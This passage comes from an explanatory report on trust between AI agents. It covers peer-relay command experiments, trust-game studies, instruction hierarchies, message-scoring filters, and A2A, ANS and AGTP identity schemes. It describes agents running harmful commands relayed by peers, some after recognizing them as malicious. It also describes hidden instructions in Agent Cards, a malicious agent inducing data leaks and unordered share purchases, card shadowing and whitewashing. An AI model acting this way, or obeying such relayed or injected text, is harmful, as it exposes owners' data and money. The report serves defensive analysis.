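The receiving agent's system prompt may explain part of the result. It described the agent's role as completing specific operations for other agents, efficiently and securely, but didn't specify who owned those agents, which requests were off limits or when to ask a person. An agent that carries out a caller's command under these instructions may do so without judging whether the caller is reliable.

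In 11 combinations, the model identified a request that came directly from a user as malicious but ran the command anyway. Trust in the sender cannot explain these cases, because the model had already recognized the danger.

The routes also differ in wording. In the paper's published example of the peer attack, the receiving agent got only the bare command, without the pressure in the user's message. That pressure is a warning sign. Models identified 27 of the 54 urgent requests from users as malicious, but only 6 of the 54 overriding ones. A careful model may have refused the user because the message looked like an attack, and obeyed the peer because the bare command looked like routine work.

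Lupinacci and colleagues also gave three of the models a restricted tool that could only check whether another computer was reachable. The attack still worked when the request came from a user or a document. It failed with all three models when the request came from a peer, because the receiving agent picked out the network address it needed and ignored the rest of the message. With a more capable tool, all three obeyed the peer again. General trust in peers would not produce this pattern. The researchers describe the flaw as "capability implies permission", meaning the agent runs a command because it has a tool that can run it.

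However, the system prompt for the user route also said that requests could contain commands to carry out. Both prompts therefore encouraged obedience, yet the four careful models still complied more often with peers than with users. To separate trust from obedience, an experiment would have to keep the role, wording and tool the same and change only the sender's label. It could also compare a colleague with an agent from an unknown company. Without such a test, this experiment firmly supports only the narrower conclusion that a model whose job is to carry out other agents' commands will often carry out harmful ones.

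The owner of such an agent faces the same risk either way. The system prompt in effect gives every caller the same prior trust, so a bad agent gets that trust just by reaching the receiving agent. The same trust also applies to every command, whatever is at stake.

None of the 18 models dates from 2026. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tested somewhat newer models in a different way. They gave the models questions from GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, together with the answers and reasoning of four peers. One peer was always right, and the other three argued for wrong answers. The models had no information about the peers' past performance.

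| Model | Correct when working alone | Correct after reading the peers' reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 82.5% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 80.0% |
| Qwen 3-30B | 72.5% | 65.0% |

The test had only 40 questions, so each was worth 2.5 percentage points. Even so, the strongest models did not simply adopt the majority's answer, although three of their four peers were misleading them. The test measured only whether models believed their peers' answers, while the Calabria experiment tested whether models acted on what a peer told them to do. A model that rejects a peer's false answer to a physics question may still run a command from that peer.

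### The trust game

An earlier experiment seems to suggest the opposite. In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) had models play the trust game, a standard economics experiment. One player receives $10 and may send any part of it to a partner, who receives three times the amount sent and may return some of it. The amount sent is the measure of trust. The models, which included GPT-4, Llama 2 and Vicuna, an early open model, each took the roles of 53 invented people with different names, jobs and backgrounds.

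Most models sent more money to a partner identified as human than to one identified as another language model agent. Vicuna-33b, for example, sent $0.40 more than its usual amount to a human and $0.84 less to an agent. On this measure, most models had lower prior trust in agents than in humans.

However, the amount sent may reflect generosity as well as trust. Xie and colleagues also used a version of the game in which the partner can't return anything, so the player has no selfish reason to send money. People sent an average of $6.00 in the normal game and $3.60 in this version, while GPT-4 sent $6.90 and $6.30. Only about $0.60 of GPT-4's payment therefore depended on the partner being able to return money, and most of the rest looks like generosity. Lower payments to an agent may therefore reflect lower expected reliability or less generosity toward software. The models were also playing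 human characters, who might favor other humans.

Another version of the game is closer to the threshold calculation for a relying agent. A player who refuses to trust keeps $10. A player who trusts gets $15 if the partner cooperates and $8 if it doesn't. Trusting therefore risks $2 to gain $5, and it pays on average if the probability of cooperation is above 2/7, or about 0.29. As the researchers raised this probability, more of GPT-4's characters chose to trust, similar to human players. Vicuna-13b didn't show this trend. A weak model can therefore fail to use a trust score in its decisions even when the score is accurate.

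GPT-4 also sent $0.55 more than usual when the partner was a woman and $0.21 less when the partner was a man. This is a stereotype as the 2010 learning method uses the term, but the model had not learned it from dealing with these partners, and a single game would not correct it.

Most models sent less money when told that they must not trust the other player, and one older OpenAI model cut its payment by $1.26. Only a few, including GPT-4, also sent more when told to trust. Developers may therefore find it easier to make an agent more suspicious than more trusting.

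The two experiments are compatible because the models had different instructions. The receiving agent in the Calabria experiment had been told to carry out its callers' operations, while a player in the trust game considers whether a partner will return a favor and has not been told to obey that partner. The trust game's models are also several generations old, so their preference for humans is weak evidence about current models. That preference does show that high trust in other agents is not a fixed property of language models.

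### Rules that rank sources of instruction

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution set out whose instructions a model should follow. In the 2025 versions of the Model Spec, OpenAI's own rules rank highest, followed by instructions from the application's developer and then those from the user. Quoted text, attached files and tool outputs have no authority by default, so the model should treat any instructions in them as information and follow them only if someone with authority has told it to.

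Anthropic's constitution, which the company published in January 2026, recognizes three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and users. Operators and users are defined by their role in the conversation, so an AI agent can be either. An orchestrator, which divides a job among subagents, acts as an operator or user towards them. It should treat the reports they send back as information. A model should also treat instructions from any other agent that is not a principal as information. If an agent relays an approval that it had no authority to give, the model should treat the message as a report that somebody approved.

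The Model Spec has much the same effect in a typical pipeline, because a subagent's work usually returns to the orchestrator as tool output. In both cases, the same agent can have a user's authority when it assigns a task but no authority when it reports a result.

Such a rule sets a prior by role, so it applies from the first message, without any record of the sender's conduct. But the prior is about whether to obey the sender, which is different from whether the sender is reliable. A subagent may be an excellent source of facts without having any authority, and a user with full authority to place orders may be badly mistaken about a supplier.

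The rule also protects only the point where outside text enters the pipeline. If the purchasing agent accepts the bad quote and tells the payment agent to send $9,000, the order comes from the payment agent's own principal, so the payment agent has no reason to disregard it based on its source. A dishonest seller doesn't need a principal's role if it can persuade an agent that has one. The seller can also gain that role by accident, when a programmer puts outside text into the part of the input reserved for the user.

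This complicates the Calabria result. The first version describes a calling agent that found the harmful command in a document and passed it to a second agent. Under the developers' rules, the calling agent should have treated the command as information and not passed it on. The second agent's caller had the role of a user, but the second agent should still have refused because the command was dangerous, as it should have if a person had sent it. Ranking the sources correctly would have prevented the calling agent's error but not the second agent's.

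The experiment's document results give some evidence of how well models follow the ranking, since a command hidden in a document has no authority under either set of rules. The four OpenAI models obeyed users in 20 of 24 combinations, documents in 14 and peers in 20. The two Anthropic models obeyed users in 3 of 12, documents in 2 and peers in 9. Both groups obeyed documents less often than users, as the rules require, but OpenAI's models obeyed documents in more than half the combinations. OpenAI had published versions of its Model Spec before it released GPT-4.1. The Claude models predate Anthropic's constitution, so their results can't show whether it works.

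*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) attributes every attack it covers in the research on agents' tools to the same failure, "principal trust inversion". It also found that research concentrates on immediate attacks. Only 6.3% of the classifications across its 116 papers concerned slow or dormant threats to groups of agents, to the wider ecosystem of tools and suppliers, or to governance. No benchmark in the survey tested attacks that build up over several sessions, so the survey can't show whether a model keeps to the ranking after weeks of apparently normal work with a peer.

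### Learning from a peer's record

Even with a ranking by role, a model has to work out which of its peers to believe. Zhou and colleagues first examined whether models use a peer's past performance when it is available. They trained two small models on mathematics and coding problems. For each problem, the model saw two peers' answers to that problem and to five earlier ones. One peer was always right and the other always wrong.

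After training, one of the models, Qwen 2.5-3B, solved 86.5% of the mathematics problems when it could read its peers' reasoning. Zhou and colleagues then swapped the peers' behavior on the final problem, so that the peer with the perfect record was wrong. The model's accuracy fell only to 81.1%. It should have dropped sharply if the model had relied on the record, so the model was mostly judging the current answers and ignoring the record.

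The researchers also tested what happened when both peers were wrong. When the model saw only the peers' answers, without their reasoning, its accuracy fell to 5.4%, compared with 64.9% for a version trained to work alone. The model had learned to choose between its peers and had largely stopped solving the problem itself, which worked in training because one peer was always right.

Epistemic Context Learning divides the task into two steps to prevent this. In the first step, the model receives only the peers' earlier answers and writes an assessment of their reliability, so a persuasive new argument cannot sway its assessment. In the second, it receives this assessment, the new question and the peers' new answers, but not the earlier ones. In one version, the model must end the first step by naming the most trustworthy peer, and training gives it a reward of 1 for the right name and 0 for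 a wrong one.

When Zhou and colleagues instead added the same reward to training in a single step, Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 73.0% to 62.2% with answers only. The model had found clues in the current answers that let it earn the reward without analyzing the past.

The main tests used four peers and five earlier questions. In the harder setting, all four peers were copies of the same model. One defended the correct answer, and the others introduced small errors that led to wrong answers. The table shows how often the relying model named the right peer. Guessing would give 25%. MMLU-Pro is a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. The labels "answers" and "reasoning" refer to what the model would see from its peers in the second step.

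| Model | MMLU-Pro, answers | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | GPQA, answers | GPQA, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B | 96.7% | 98.9% | 52.5% | 50.0% |
| Qwen 3-8B | 86.7% | 82.2% | 40.0% | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 85.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 98.9% | 98.9% | 90.0% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.8% | 100.0% | 92.5% | 92.5% |

The two Qwen models had special training for the task, while the larger models had only the instructions. The test sets contained 90 questions for MMLU-Pro and 40 for GPQA, so differences of a few points mean little.

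The small models probably drop sharply on GPQA because the history contains the peers' earlier answers without marking which were correct. The relying model has to judge those answers itself, and if it can't solve the earlier questions, it can't distinguish a good record from a bad one. The standard trust formula avoids this problem because it starts from known outcomes. Where outcomes are available, as with deliveries of pump seals, simply counting them may be the safer method.

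Better judgments of peers generally led to better answers. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen 3-4B answered 78.9% of questions correctly when it could read the peers' reasoning but had no history, and 90.0% with the new method. The much larger Qwen 3-30B reached 81.1% without history. Qwen 3-8B, which often picked the wrong peer, improved only from 50.0% to 52.5% on GPQA.

Models that trust a peer because of its good record can be misled when that peer gives a wrong answer. When Zhou and colleagues made the reliable peer give a wrong answer and an unreliable one the right answer, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on GPQA fell from 97.5% to 35.0% in one version of the test, well below the 90.0% it scored without any peers. GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell less, from 85.0% to 75.0%. A bad agent could therefore gain trust by giving five correct answers, then use that trust to pass off a false one.

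The method also cannot help with a true stranger, because it needs a history. That history is tied to a name, which attackers can exploit when agents have different owners and nobody checks their identities. In the version that names a peer, the model must pick the most trustworthy peer even if none deserves trust, and it does not produce a score that a relying agent could compare with a threshold.

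### Scoring the message

A newcomer has no record, but its first message can still provide evidence. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) presents A-Trust, a method that scores each message based on how a language model processes it. The method uses attention, which determines how strongly each part of a text affects how the model processes another part. A model has many attention heads, which do this in parallel and respond to different features of the text.

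He and colleagues assembled more than 20,000 messages, some sound and the rest each with one of six faults: factual errors, faulty logic, irrelevance, bias, lack of clarity or poor language. When they ran the messages through Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the faulty ones generally drew more attention, and different faults activated different attention heads.

To score a new message, the software measures how much attention each head gives it and averages the result over the model's layers. Six simple statistical models then turn these averages into a probability for each fault. The software blocks the message if any probability exceeds its threshold. For factual errors, it uses two thresholds and sends uncertain cases to another model that can search the web.

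In tests with groups of agents under four kinds of attack, A-Trust flagged 77% to 90% of malicious messages, and 7% to 10% of messages in normal operation. GPT-4o, when asked to rate the messages, caught 50% to 68% of the malicious ones. A-Trust's attention method was also faster, taking 0.41 seconds per message compared with 11.71 for GPT-4o. It doesn't need access to the internals of the agents it monitors, because Llama can read messages that other models write.

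A filter that blocked suspicious messages greatly reduced the success of an attack that altered messages in transit to make the agents refuse their task. On physics questions with all agents connected, the attack's success rate fell from 94.6% to 23.5%. The filter helped less against an attack that inserted errors into an agent's output. That attack raised the share of wrong final answers from 39.6% to 74.5%, and the filter lowered the share to 49.1%. Without an attack, the filter slightly raised the share of wrong answers, from 39.6% to 42.6%.

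The value of a flag depends on how common malicious messages are. If the filter catches 84% of them and wrongly flags 8% of the others, a flag multiplies the odds that a message is malicious by about ten. When one message in a hundred is malicious, only about 10% of flagged messages are malicious, so most of the messages blocked would be harmless.

He et al. choose each threshold to maximize the share of faulty messages caught minus the share of sound messages blocked. This gives equal weight to missing 1% of the faulty messages and blocking 1% of the sound ones, regardless of what the messages could cause.

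The system also keeps a record for each agent. In one test, it removed an agent if more than 80% of its messages over the last 20 tasks had been flagged. This removed every attacking agent and no honest ones, but the attackers in that test misbehaved persistently. At the same detection rates, an agent that sends malicious messages half the time would have about 46% of its messages flagged, so it would normally stay in the system. He et al. argue that their two layers of checks would expose an agent that first builds trust and then attacks, but they did not test this.

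Factual errors are the hardest fault to detect from attention alone. At the chosen threshold, the method caught 91% of false statements but also flagged 33% of the messages without factual errors. A web search can correct some of the method's mistakes, but it can't verify a private intention. A seller's promise to deliver pump seals after payment can be clear, relevant and consistent with every public fact, even if the seller doesn't plan to deliver them.

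## Agent Cards and registered names: checking who an agent is

A purchasing agent can't tell a seller's intentions from its message, but it can try to find out who the seller is. If the selling agent belongs to a company that has supplied the manufacturer for years, the purchasing agent can judge it by that company's record. How firmly it can establish that the seller belongs to the company depends partly on the protocol through which the two agents meet.

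Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol that lets agents with different owners find each other and hand over tasks. Google published it in April 2025 and donated it two months later to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. Version 1.0 followed in March 2026.

### Discovery and first contact

An agent that accepts work through A2A has an Agent Card, a machine-readable file that its operator publishes at a fixed path on a web domain. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, describes how a purchasing agent uses a seller's card. The purchasing agent starts with the seller's domain, which it may get from a catalog or its owner's settings. It downloads the card over an encrypted connection, and the website's certificate confirms that the file came from that domain. The purchasing agent then picks the first address on the card whose technical format it supports,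 gets any login details it needs through a separate channel, and sends its first message. The seller either answers at once or opens a task and reports its progress.

| Part of the card | What it contains | What the purchasing agent can check |
|---|---|---|
| Name and description | Free text about the agent | Nothing directly |
| Provider | A company's name and web address | Whether the address matches the card's domain |
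| Skills | Names, tags and sample requests | Only by giving the agent work |
| Capabilities | Technical features, such as live progress updates | By using the feature |
| Interfaces | Addresses that accept requests | Whether each address is on the expected domain |
| Security schemes | How a caller must log in | By logging in |
| Signatures | Optional digital signatures | Whether anyone has changed the card since the key's holder signed it |

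The seller's operator writes all of this, and can list "certified pump seals" as a skill without having the seals or a certificate for them. A2A also treats the agent behind the card as opaque, so a caller learns nothing about its model, tools or plans.

Attackers can also use the card itself, because the relying agent's software may pass the card's text to a language model. Ghumare warns that the descriptions and sample requests can contain hidden instructions to that model, and advises developers to treat every card as untrusted input.

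### What a signature on the card proves

Version 1.0 lets operators sign their cards but doesn't require it, and it advises callers to verify at least one signature before they trust a card. In AG2, a framework for building agents, signing a card and verifying one are separate options that a developer has to turn on, according to the documentation page *card signing*. An honest seller's card may therefore be unsigned because nobody turned signing on.

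To sign a card, the operator's software puts its contents into a standard form, so that the same information always produces the same sequence of characters. It then signs the result with a private key that only the operator holds. The purchasing agent puts the card it received into the same form and checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has changed even one character, such as a digit in an address, the check fails.

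Checking the signature on an agent's card protects against shadowing, an attack in which a fraudster copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address that receives the work. But the protection depends on where the purchasing agent gets the public key. A signature can include a web address for the key. If the purchasing agent accepts a key from any such address, the fraudster can sign the altered card with a new key, point to that key, and pass the check. The purchasing agent has to use a key it already trusts, or at least accept only a key from the domain it expects.

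Even with the right key, the signature shows only that the key's holder approved the card's text. Ghumare writes, "Signing fixes card integrity. It does not fix identity." The relying agent must still decide whether it wants to deal with the organization behind the key.

### The odds test for a card

In the odds test, a card's value depends on how much more often good agents have one than bad agents do. That ratio is about 1, because every seller that wants business through A2A needs a card, whether or not it plans to deliver, and publishing one takes a few minutes. If the purchasing agent gave the seller a 0.5 chance of being good before reading the card, its estimate should still be 0.5 afterwards, far below the 0.9 it needs for the $9,000 advance. A signature made with the seller's own key barely changes this, because a fraudster can make one just as easily.

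A well-made card could even count slightly against a seller. APIs.io, a directory of web services, checked the cards of 421 providers for its page *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, and 258 (61%) passed every structural check for version 1.0. If honest sellers' cards pass at this rate and fraudsters' cards always pass, the likelihood ratio for honesty is 0.61, and a flawless card lowers the probability that a seller is honest from 0.5 to 0.38. The assumption about fraudsters is invented, but the example shows why a relying agent shouldn't reward a card for looking professional.

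A card is more useful when it contains something the relying agent can check elsewhere. If the seller gives a company registration number, the purchasing agent can look up the company's age and address in the official register. That evidence comes from the register, and the purchasing agent still has to establish that the seller's agent acts for that company.

### Trust that outlasts the first contact

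Identifying an agent at the start of a session also gives little indication of what it will do later in the session. In 2025 Unit 42, the threat research group at Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this with two agents that communicated through A2A. A financial assistant asked a research assistant, which the team had made malicious, for market news. Before returning the news, the research assistant used the open session to send requests of its own. In one demonstration the financial assistant revealed confidential information, and in another it bought shares that its user had not ordered. An ordinary user would have seen only the news summary.

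Unit 42 found no flaw in A2A and had not seen the attack in real use. The same problem can arise in any protocol that lets agents hold a continuing conversation. Signed cards would prevent an outsider from impersonating the research assistant, but they would not have helped here, because the financial assistant was connected to the agent it meant to contact.

The financial assistant in effect required no more trust for a share purchase than for a news request. A relying agent can avoid this by comparing the trust score with a new threshold for each action, even within one session. If the seal supplier's agent sends new bank details halfway through an order, the purchasing agent should treat them as a new, high-stakes request. Unit 42 recommends that a person approve such actions through a separate channel that the language model can't influence.

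### Registering an agent under a domain name

The Agent Name Service (ANS) is meant to add the identity check that A2A lacks. The original proposal, *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025), describes a directory in which a registration authority checks each applicant before a certificate authority issues it a certificate. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the names and ties each one to a domain in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's public directory of names and addresses.

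Registration starts with domain validation, the same automated check that most websites pass to get their certificates:

1. The seller's operator asks to register an agent at, say, quotes.pumpseals.example.
2. The registration authority sends the operator a random value.
3. The operator puts a response based on that value in the domain's DNS records or on its web server, where only someone who controls the domain should be able to write.
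4. The registration authority looks up the response itself and checks that it matches.

A match proves that the applicant controlled the domain at that moment. It doesn't prove that the applicant is a seal manufacturer, or even that it obtained control honestly, since someone who broke into the operator's DNS account would also pass. The authority repeats the check when the operator renews the registration or registers a new version of the agent.

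The agent then has an ordinary website certificate for the domain and a second certificate for a name that includes the version number, such as ans://v1.0.0.quotes.pumpseals.example. An operator that changes the agent's software must register a new version and get a new certificate for it. Courtney and colleagues want to prevent a supplier from passing a security audit and then quietly replacing the model that the auditors examined.

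However, the certificate proves only which version the operator declared. ANS monitors compare the agent's DNS records and published files with the registered ones, but they don't inspect the running program. An operator that changes the model without registering a new version can keep its valid certificate. Detecting this requires evidence about the software itself, such as remote attestation, which Courtney and colleagues leave to future work.

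### How the public log works

The registration authority records the registration in a transparency log before it hands over the certificates. The log is a public list whose operator can add entries but can't change or remove any without detection. In *why the agent economy needs a digital passport*, GoDaddy compares the log with Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs that already tracks website certificates. GoDaddy sells domain names and is one of the main companies behind ANS.

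The log relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. In practice, nobody can find two different pieces of data with the same hash. The log's software hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs, and hashes each pair. It repeats this until one hash remains, called the root, which the log's operator signs. Changing any entry, however old, would change the root.

This structure, a Merkle tree, allows two kinds of proof. An inclusion proof shows that a registration is in the log. The operator supplies the neighboring hash at each level between the entry and the root, and the purchasing agent combines these hashes with the hash of the entry. If the result equals the signed root, the entry is in the log. For a log of a million entries, the operator needs to supply only 20 hashes. A consistency proof shows that today's log contains everything in yesterday's log, with new entries only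 at the end.

Neither proof shows that an entry is true. If the registration authority makes a mistake or a criminal takes it over, the log will preserve a false registration as reliably as a real one. Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that one company may run both the registration authority and the log, in which case no independent party checks the entries. They propose regularly publishing the root on a separate public ledger. That would expose an operator that rewrote old entries or showed different logs to different callers, but it wouldn't stop an operator from adding new false entries.

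The log deters fraud only if somebody reads it. The real seal supplier can watch for new registrations that resemble its own name. A purchasing agent can check how long the seller has been registered and whether control of the domain has changed. If a new operator takes over a registered domain, the registration authority must revoke the earlier registration and record the revocation in the log. A fraudster may buy an expired domain for its good record, so a relying agent should reset the trust score when control changes.

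Courtney and colleagues name three levels of checking at first contact. At Bronze, the caller checks only the website certificate; at Silver, it also compares the certificate with a fingerprint in the domain's DNS records; and at Gold, it checks the log too. Other proposals, such as the AGTP draft, also base trust tiers on the method of verification. The ANS levels describe what the caller checked, so two callers can reach different levels with the same agent. If the log is unreachable, the caller falls back to the first two checks and records the downgrade. An attacker who can block access to the log can therefore force a weaker check, so the purchasing agent would do better to postpone a $9,000 payment until the log is available again.

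### A fraudster can own a domain

To illustrate the problem, Courtney and colleagues describe a company's payment agent that has to wire $50,000 to a supplier. An attacker registers a domain that looks like the supplier's and gets a valid certificate for it, because the attacker does control the look-alike domain.

ANS has the same limitation, since it begins with the same domain check. The attacker can register an agent at the look-alike domain, receive both certificates and appear in the log. All the proofs will then succeed, but they confirm only that the agent belongs to the look-alike domain. The payment agent can recognize that domain as wrong only if it already has the right one from another source, such as a signed contract.

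How useful the registration is therefore depends on what the relying agent already knows. The following percentages are invented. Suppose first that the manufacturer has its regular supplier's domain on file and wants to know whether a message comes from that supplier. The supplier passes the check 99% of the time, and an impostor passes 1% of the time, by breaking into the domain. A pass is therefore 99 times as likely from the supplier as from an impostor, and it raises the probability that the message is from the supplier from 0.5 to 0.99. The purchasing agent can then use the supplier's past deliveries to set the trust score.

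Now suppose the seller is a stranger and the question is whether it will deliver. If 95% of honest sellers and 90% of dishonest ones register, the likelihood ratio is 1.06 and the probability that the seller is honest rises only from 0.5 to 0.51, so registration is little better than an unsigned card as evidence of honesty.

Optional evidence can raise this ratio. The registrant can get a website certificate whose issuer has also checked the organization behind the domain. It can also provide a Legal Entity Identifier, an international code for a registered company or other legal body. Both take more effort to obtain than a domain, although a fraudster can set up a shell company to get them. The identifier also makes whitewashing harder, because a scoring service can combine the records of all domains that belong to the same company. But a seller with a bad record can leave the identifier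 out, and its absence is a useful warning only once most honest sellers provide one.

In this design, independent auditors and scoring services judge how well an agent behaves, and the registration authority does not. The scoring services collect records of payments and disputes. The project's website, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, makes the same distinction: "ANS establishes identity. Applications still decide what a peer may do."

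### Six things trust can rest on

Identity is only one basis for trusting an unfamiliar agent. In *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, Hu and Rong (2025) compare six, which they call brief, claim, proof, stake, reputation and constraint.

| Basis | What the relying agent depends on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | A verifiable credential, usually from a third party | The issuer may be careless, or the credential may be out of date |
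| Claim | The agent's description of itself | Nobody has checked it |
| Proof | Cryptographic evidence of what the agent did or what software it runs | It is costly, and many tasks can't be verified this way |
| Stake | A deposit that the agent loses if it misbehaves | Somebody has to detect the misbehavior, and cheating may be worth more than the deposit |
| Reputation | Other parties' ratings | Newcomers have none, and fraudsters can fake or slowly build one |
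| Constraint | Technical limits on what the agent can do | Strict limits make the agent less useful, and it may escape them |

They classify A2A mainly under claim and constraint. The Agent Card is a claim, and companies that use the protocol are expected to limit what outside agents can reach. Website certificates and login tokens add an element of brief. This works well among companies that already know each other, since each can list the agents it accepts. In an open market, A2A does little to resist Sybil attacks because it has no shared ratings, deposits or outside checks. In these terms, ANS adds a brief about the agent's domain and a proof that the registration is in the log.

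Hu and Rong conclude that no single basis for trust is enough. A credential from a third party stops an agent from inventing a qualification, but an attacker's text can still manipulate a correctly identified agent while it works. A proof can show that an agent followed its program exactly, but the program itself may be harmful. A deposit doesn't deter an attacker who values the damage more than the money. They recommend that agents accept self-reported claims and third-party credentials for low-stakes requests such as public queries, and require proofs and deposits for actions that could cause serious harm. Reputation can help rank candidates but should never replace the other checks.

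Hu and Rong drew this conclusion from an analysis of protocol designs and did not measure how often each basis for trust fails or how much adding a second one helps. Some of their advice is also hard to apply to ordinary trade. No cryptographic proof can show today that a seller will ship pump seals next month, so the purchasing agent has to rely more on the seller's record, a deposit or payment on delivery.

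The six also affect different parts of the trust decision. Briefs, proofs and reputation can change the estimated probability that the seller will behave well, while constraints lower the threshold, as payment on delivery does. A deposit can do both if the buyer receives the money when the seller fails to deliver. Combining them helps because a purchasing agent that can't raise a stranger's trust score to 0.9 may still be able to lower the threshold to the stranger's current score.

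### Standards work in late 2026

In August 2026, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body that also hosts other agent standards. The version in use is still 1.0.0, which the software company MuleSoft supported in a November update (*A2A Connector Release Notes*, 2026). More than 150 organizations back the protocol, according to Ghumare, but Rijo counted only 5 users among 22 AI firms (*Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, 2026). A2A still has no standard registry of agents, so each relying agent's owner has to choose a catalog or build one.

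ANS is at an earlier stage. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced on November 10 that it had taken on the project, with support from 11 organizations. The project describes its published specifications as drafts under active development. Courtney and colleagues had also submitted their design to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. Their submission was an independent draft, which anyone can submit, rather than an IETF standard, and it was due to expire in October 2026.

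At its 127th meeting, in San Francisco in November 2026, the IETF discussed how to identify agents. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes sessions of two working groups and a separate session on tracing delegated work. One group maintains OAuth, a standard that lets software act on a user's behalf without the user's password. The other, WIMSE, works on identities for programs that run across several systems.

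A joint session of the two groups discussed the difference between a piece of software and one running copy of it, which existing standards often blur. A thousand copies of the same selling agent may work for a thousand different companies, some honest and some not. If the relying agent keeps one trust score for the software, the dishonest companies benefit from the honest ones' deliveries. If it keeps a score for each copy, every new copy starts with no record, and an operator can escape a bad one by restarting the program. For purchases, a score for the company that runs the agent seems more useful than either.

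When a selling agent creates a subagent to negotiate a delivery date, the purchasing agent may need to know whether the subagent has authority to agree to one, but not necessarily which program it is. Flanagan points out that knowing which software made a request is little help in deciding whether to allow it, and that an agent can show it has authority without revealing who gave it.

### The person behind the agent

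Identifying agents can expose the people who use them. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays within a budget and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. A record of visits to airline websites would show only that the person was looking for flights, but the agent's instructions also reveal the person's reasons and limits. If several services can recognize the same agent, they can combine what each has learned about its user.

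Trust scores conflict with user privacy. A relying agent can build up a record of another agent only if it can recognize that agent later, and sharing the record with others requires an identifier that they recognize too. The same identifier lets them all track the agent's user. Giving the agent a new identifier for each service would protect the user's privacy, but each new service would then have no record of the agent, and agents could easily escape a bad record by changing identifiers, which is known as whitewashing.

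Some companies want more identification than A2A offers. Engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, report in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* that the protocol doesn't carry the identity of the person who asked a question. Inside a company, an agent may need that identity to avoid showing one employee another's files. Passing it to an outside supplier would be much harder to justify.

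ANS creates some privacy risks. A person who registers a private agent under a personal domain leaves a public entry that nobody can delete. When a caller looks up an agent in the log, the log's operator can see which agent it looked up. Courtney and colleagues reduce this risk by letting an agent attach a signed proof of its log entry to its published card, so that a caller can check the entry without contacting the log. Anyone watching the network can normally see the agent's domain at the start of an encrypted connection, but the design supports a newer form of encryption that hides it.

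The two sides of a deal don't need to identify themselves equally fully. Hu and Rong accept pseudonyms for low-stakes actions but want agents to be linked to a legal entity when they take high-stakes ones. In the purchasing example, the seller asks for $9,000 in advance, so the manufacturer has good reason to demand the name of a company it could take to court. If the buyer were a private person who paid in advance, the seller would only need to know that the payment was valid and where to send the seals.

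## Trust tiers by method of verification: the AGTP draft

A register can establish who runs an agent without showing how well the agent behaves. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) proposes recording the two separately. Chris Hood, of the company Nomotic, submitted the draft to the IETF as an individual in June 2026, and it is not an adopted standard. It is one of several proposals for the Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP), which would carry agents' messages in place of HTTP, the protocol for ordinary web traffic.

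The latest revision, from October 30, does not change the tiers, the ways to reach them or the range of the score. Hood still calls it an early working draft, in which the scoring method and parts of the registration procedure are placeholders.

### A tier for identity and a score for conduct

A governance platform issues each AGTP agent a registration record, and the hash of that record is the agent's permanent ID. The agent's server publishes an Identity Document with the agent's name, owner, tier and trust score. The tier records how the platform verified the agent's identity at registration. The score, from 0 to 1, records how the agent has behaved since then. Relying agents are supposed to evaluate the two independently.

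| Tier | How the platform verified the agent's identity | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Verified | By one of three verification paths | Anything a relying agent permits, including payments and work with other organizations |
| 2, Org-Asserted | It didn't; the operator named an organization without proof | Read-only queries of documents and knowledge sources |
| 3, Experimental | It didn't | Development and testing only |

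There are three ways to reach Tier 1, the top tier. The operator can prove control of a domain, using the same kind of automated check as the Agent Name Service, or the platform can enter the registration record in a transparency log. The third way requires control of both a domain and a blockchain address. All three also require the agent's software to come in a package format called .nomo, with certificates from a certificate authority. In *Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP)*, Hood (2026) describes this format as patent pending, so the top tier depends on one person's format, although Hood says a royalty-free license will be available.

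If neither the Identity Document nor a registration record gives a tier, the server must assign Tier 2 and attach the warning "verification-incomplete". An agent that has proved nothing can therefore qualify for read-only access. A relying agent doesn't have to grant that access, and it shouldn't if the documents include confidential prices or stock levels.

The rules conflict on whether a Tier 2 agent can get wider permissions. One rule allows this if the agent has an Agent Certificate, which ties its ID to its encrypted connection. But the registration rules require Tier 1 for anything beyond reading and for all financial transactions, so it is unclear what the certificate allows.

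### The starting score

A new agent's trust score should start between 0.40 and 0.60 and stay there until the issuer has evidence about the agent. This applies to every tier, so proving control of a domain doesn't give a newcomer a higher starting score. That seems right, because a dishonest stranger can register a domain almost as easily as an honest one can.

The issuer chooses a newcomer's exact starting score. Under the standard formula with a prior weight of 2, a newcomer that starts at 0.40 needs ten successes to reach 0.90, while one that starts at 0.60 needs six. A relying agent with a threshold of 0.50 would accept a newcomer that one issuer starts at 0.60 and reject an identical one that another issuer starts at 0.40.

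The starting band also rewards whitewashing. An agent with a score of 0.30 can gain at least 0.10 by registering again, because a new record gives it a new ID. An issuer could prevent this by carrying the old score over to the same owner's new agents, but the draft doesn't require it.

### A verified agent at 0.30 and an unverified one at 0.85

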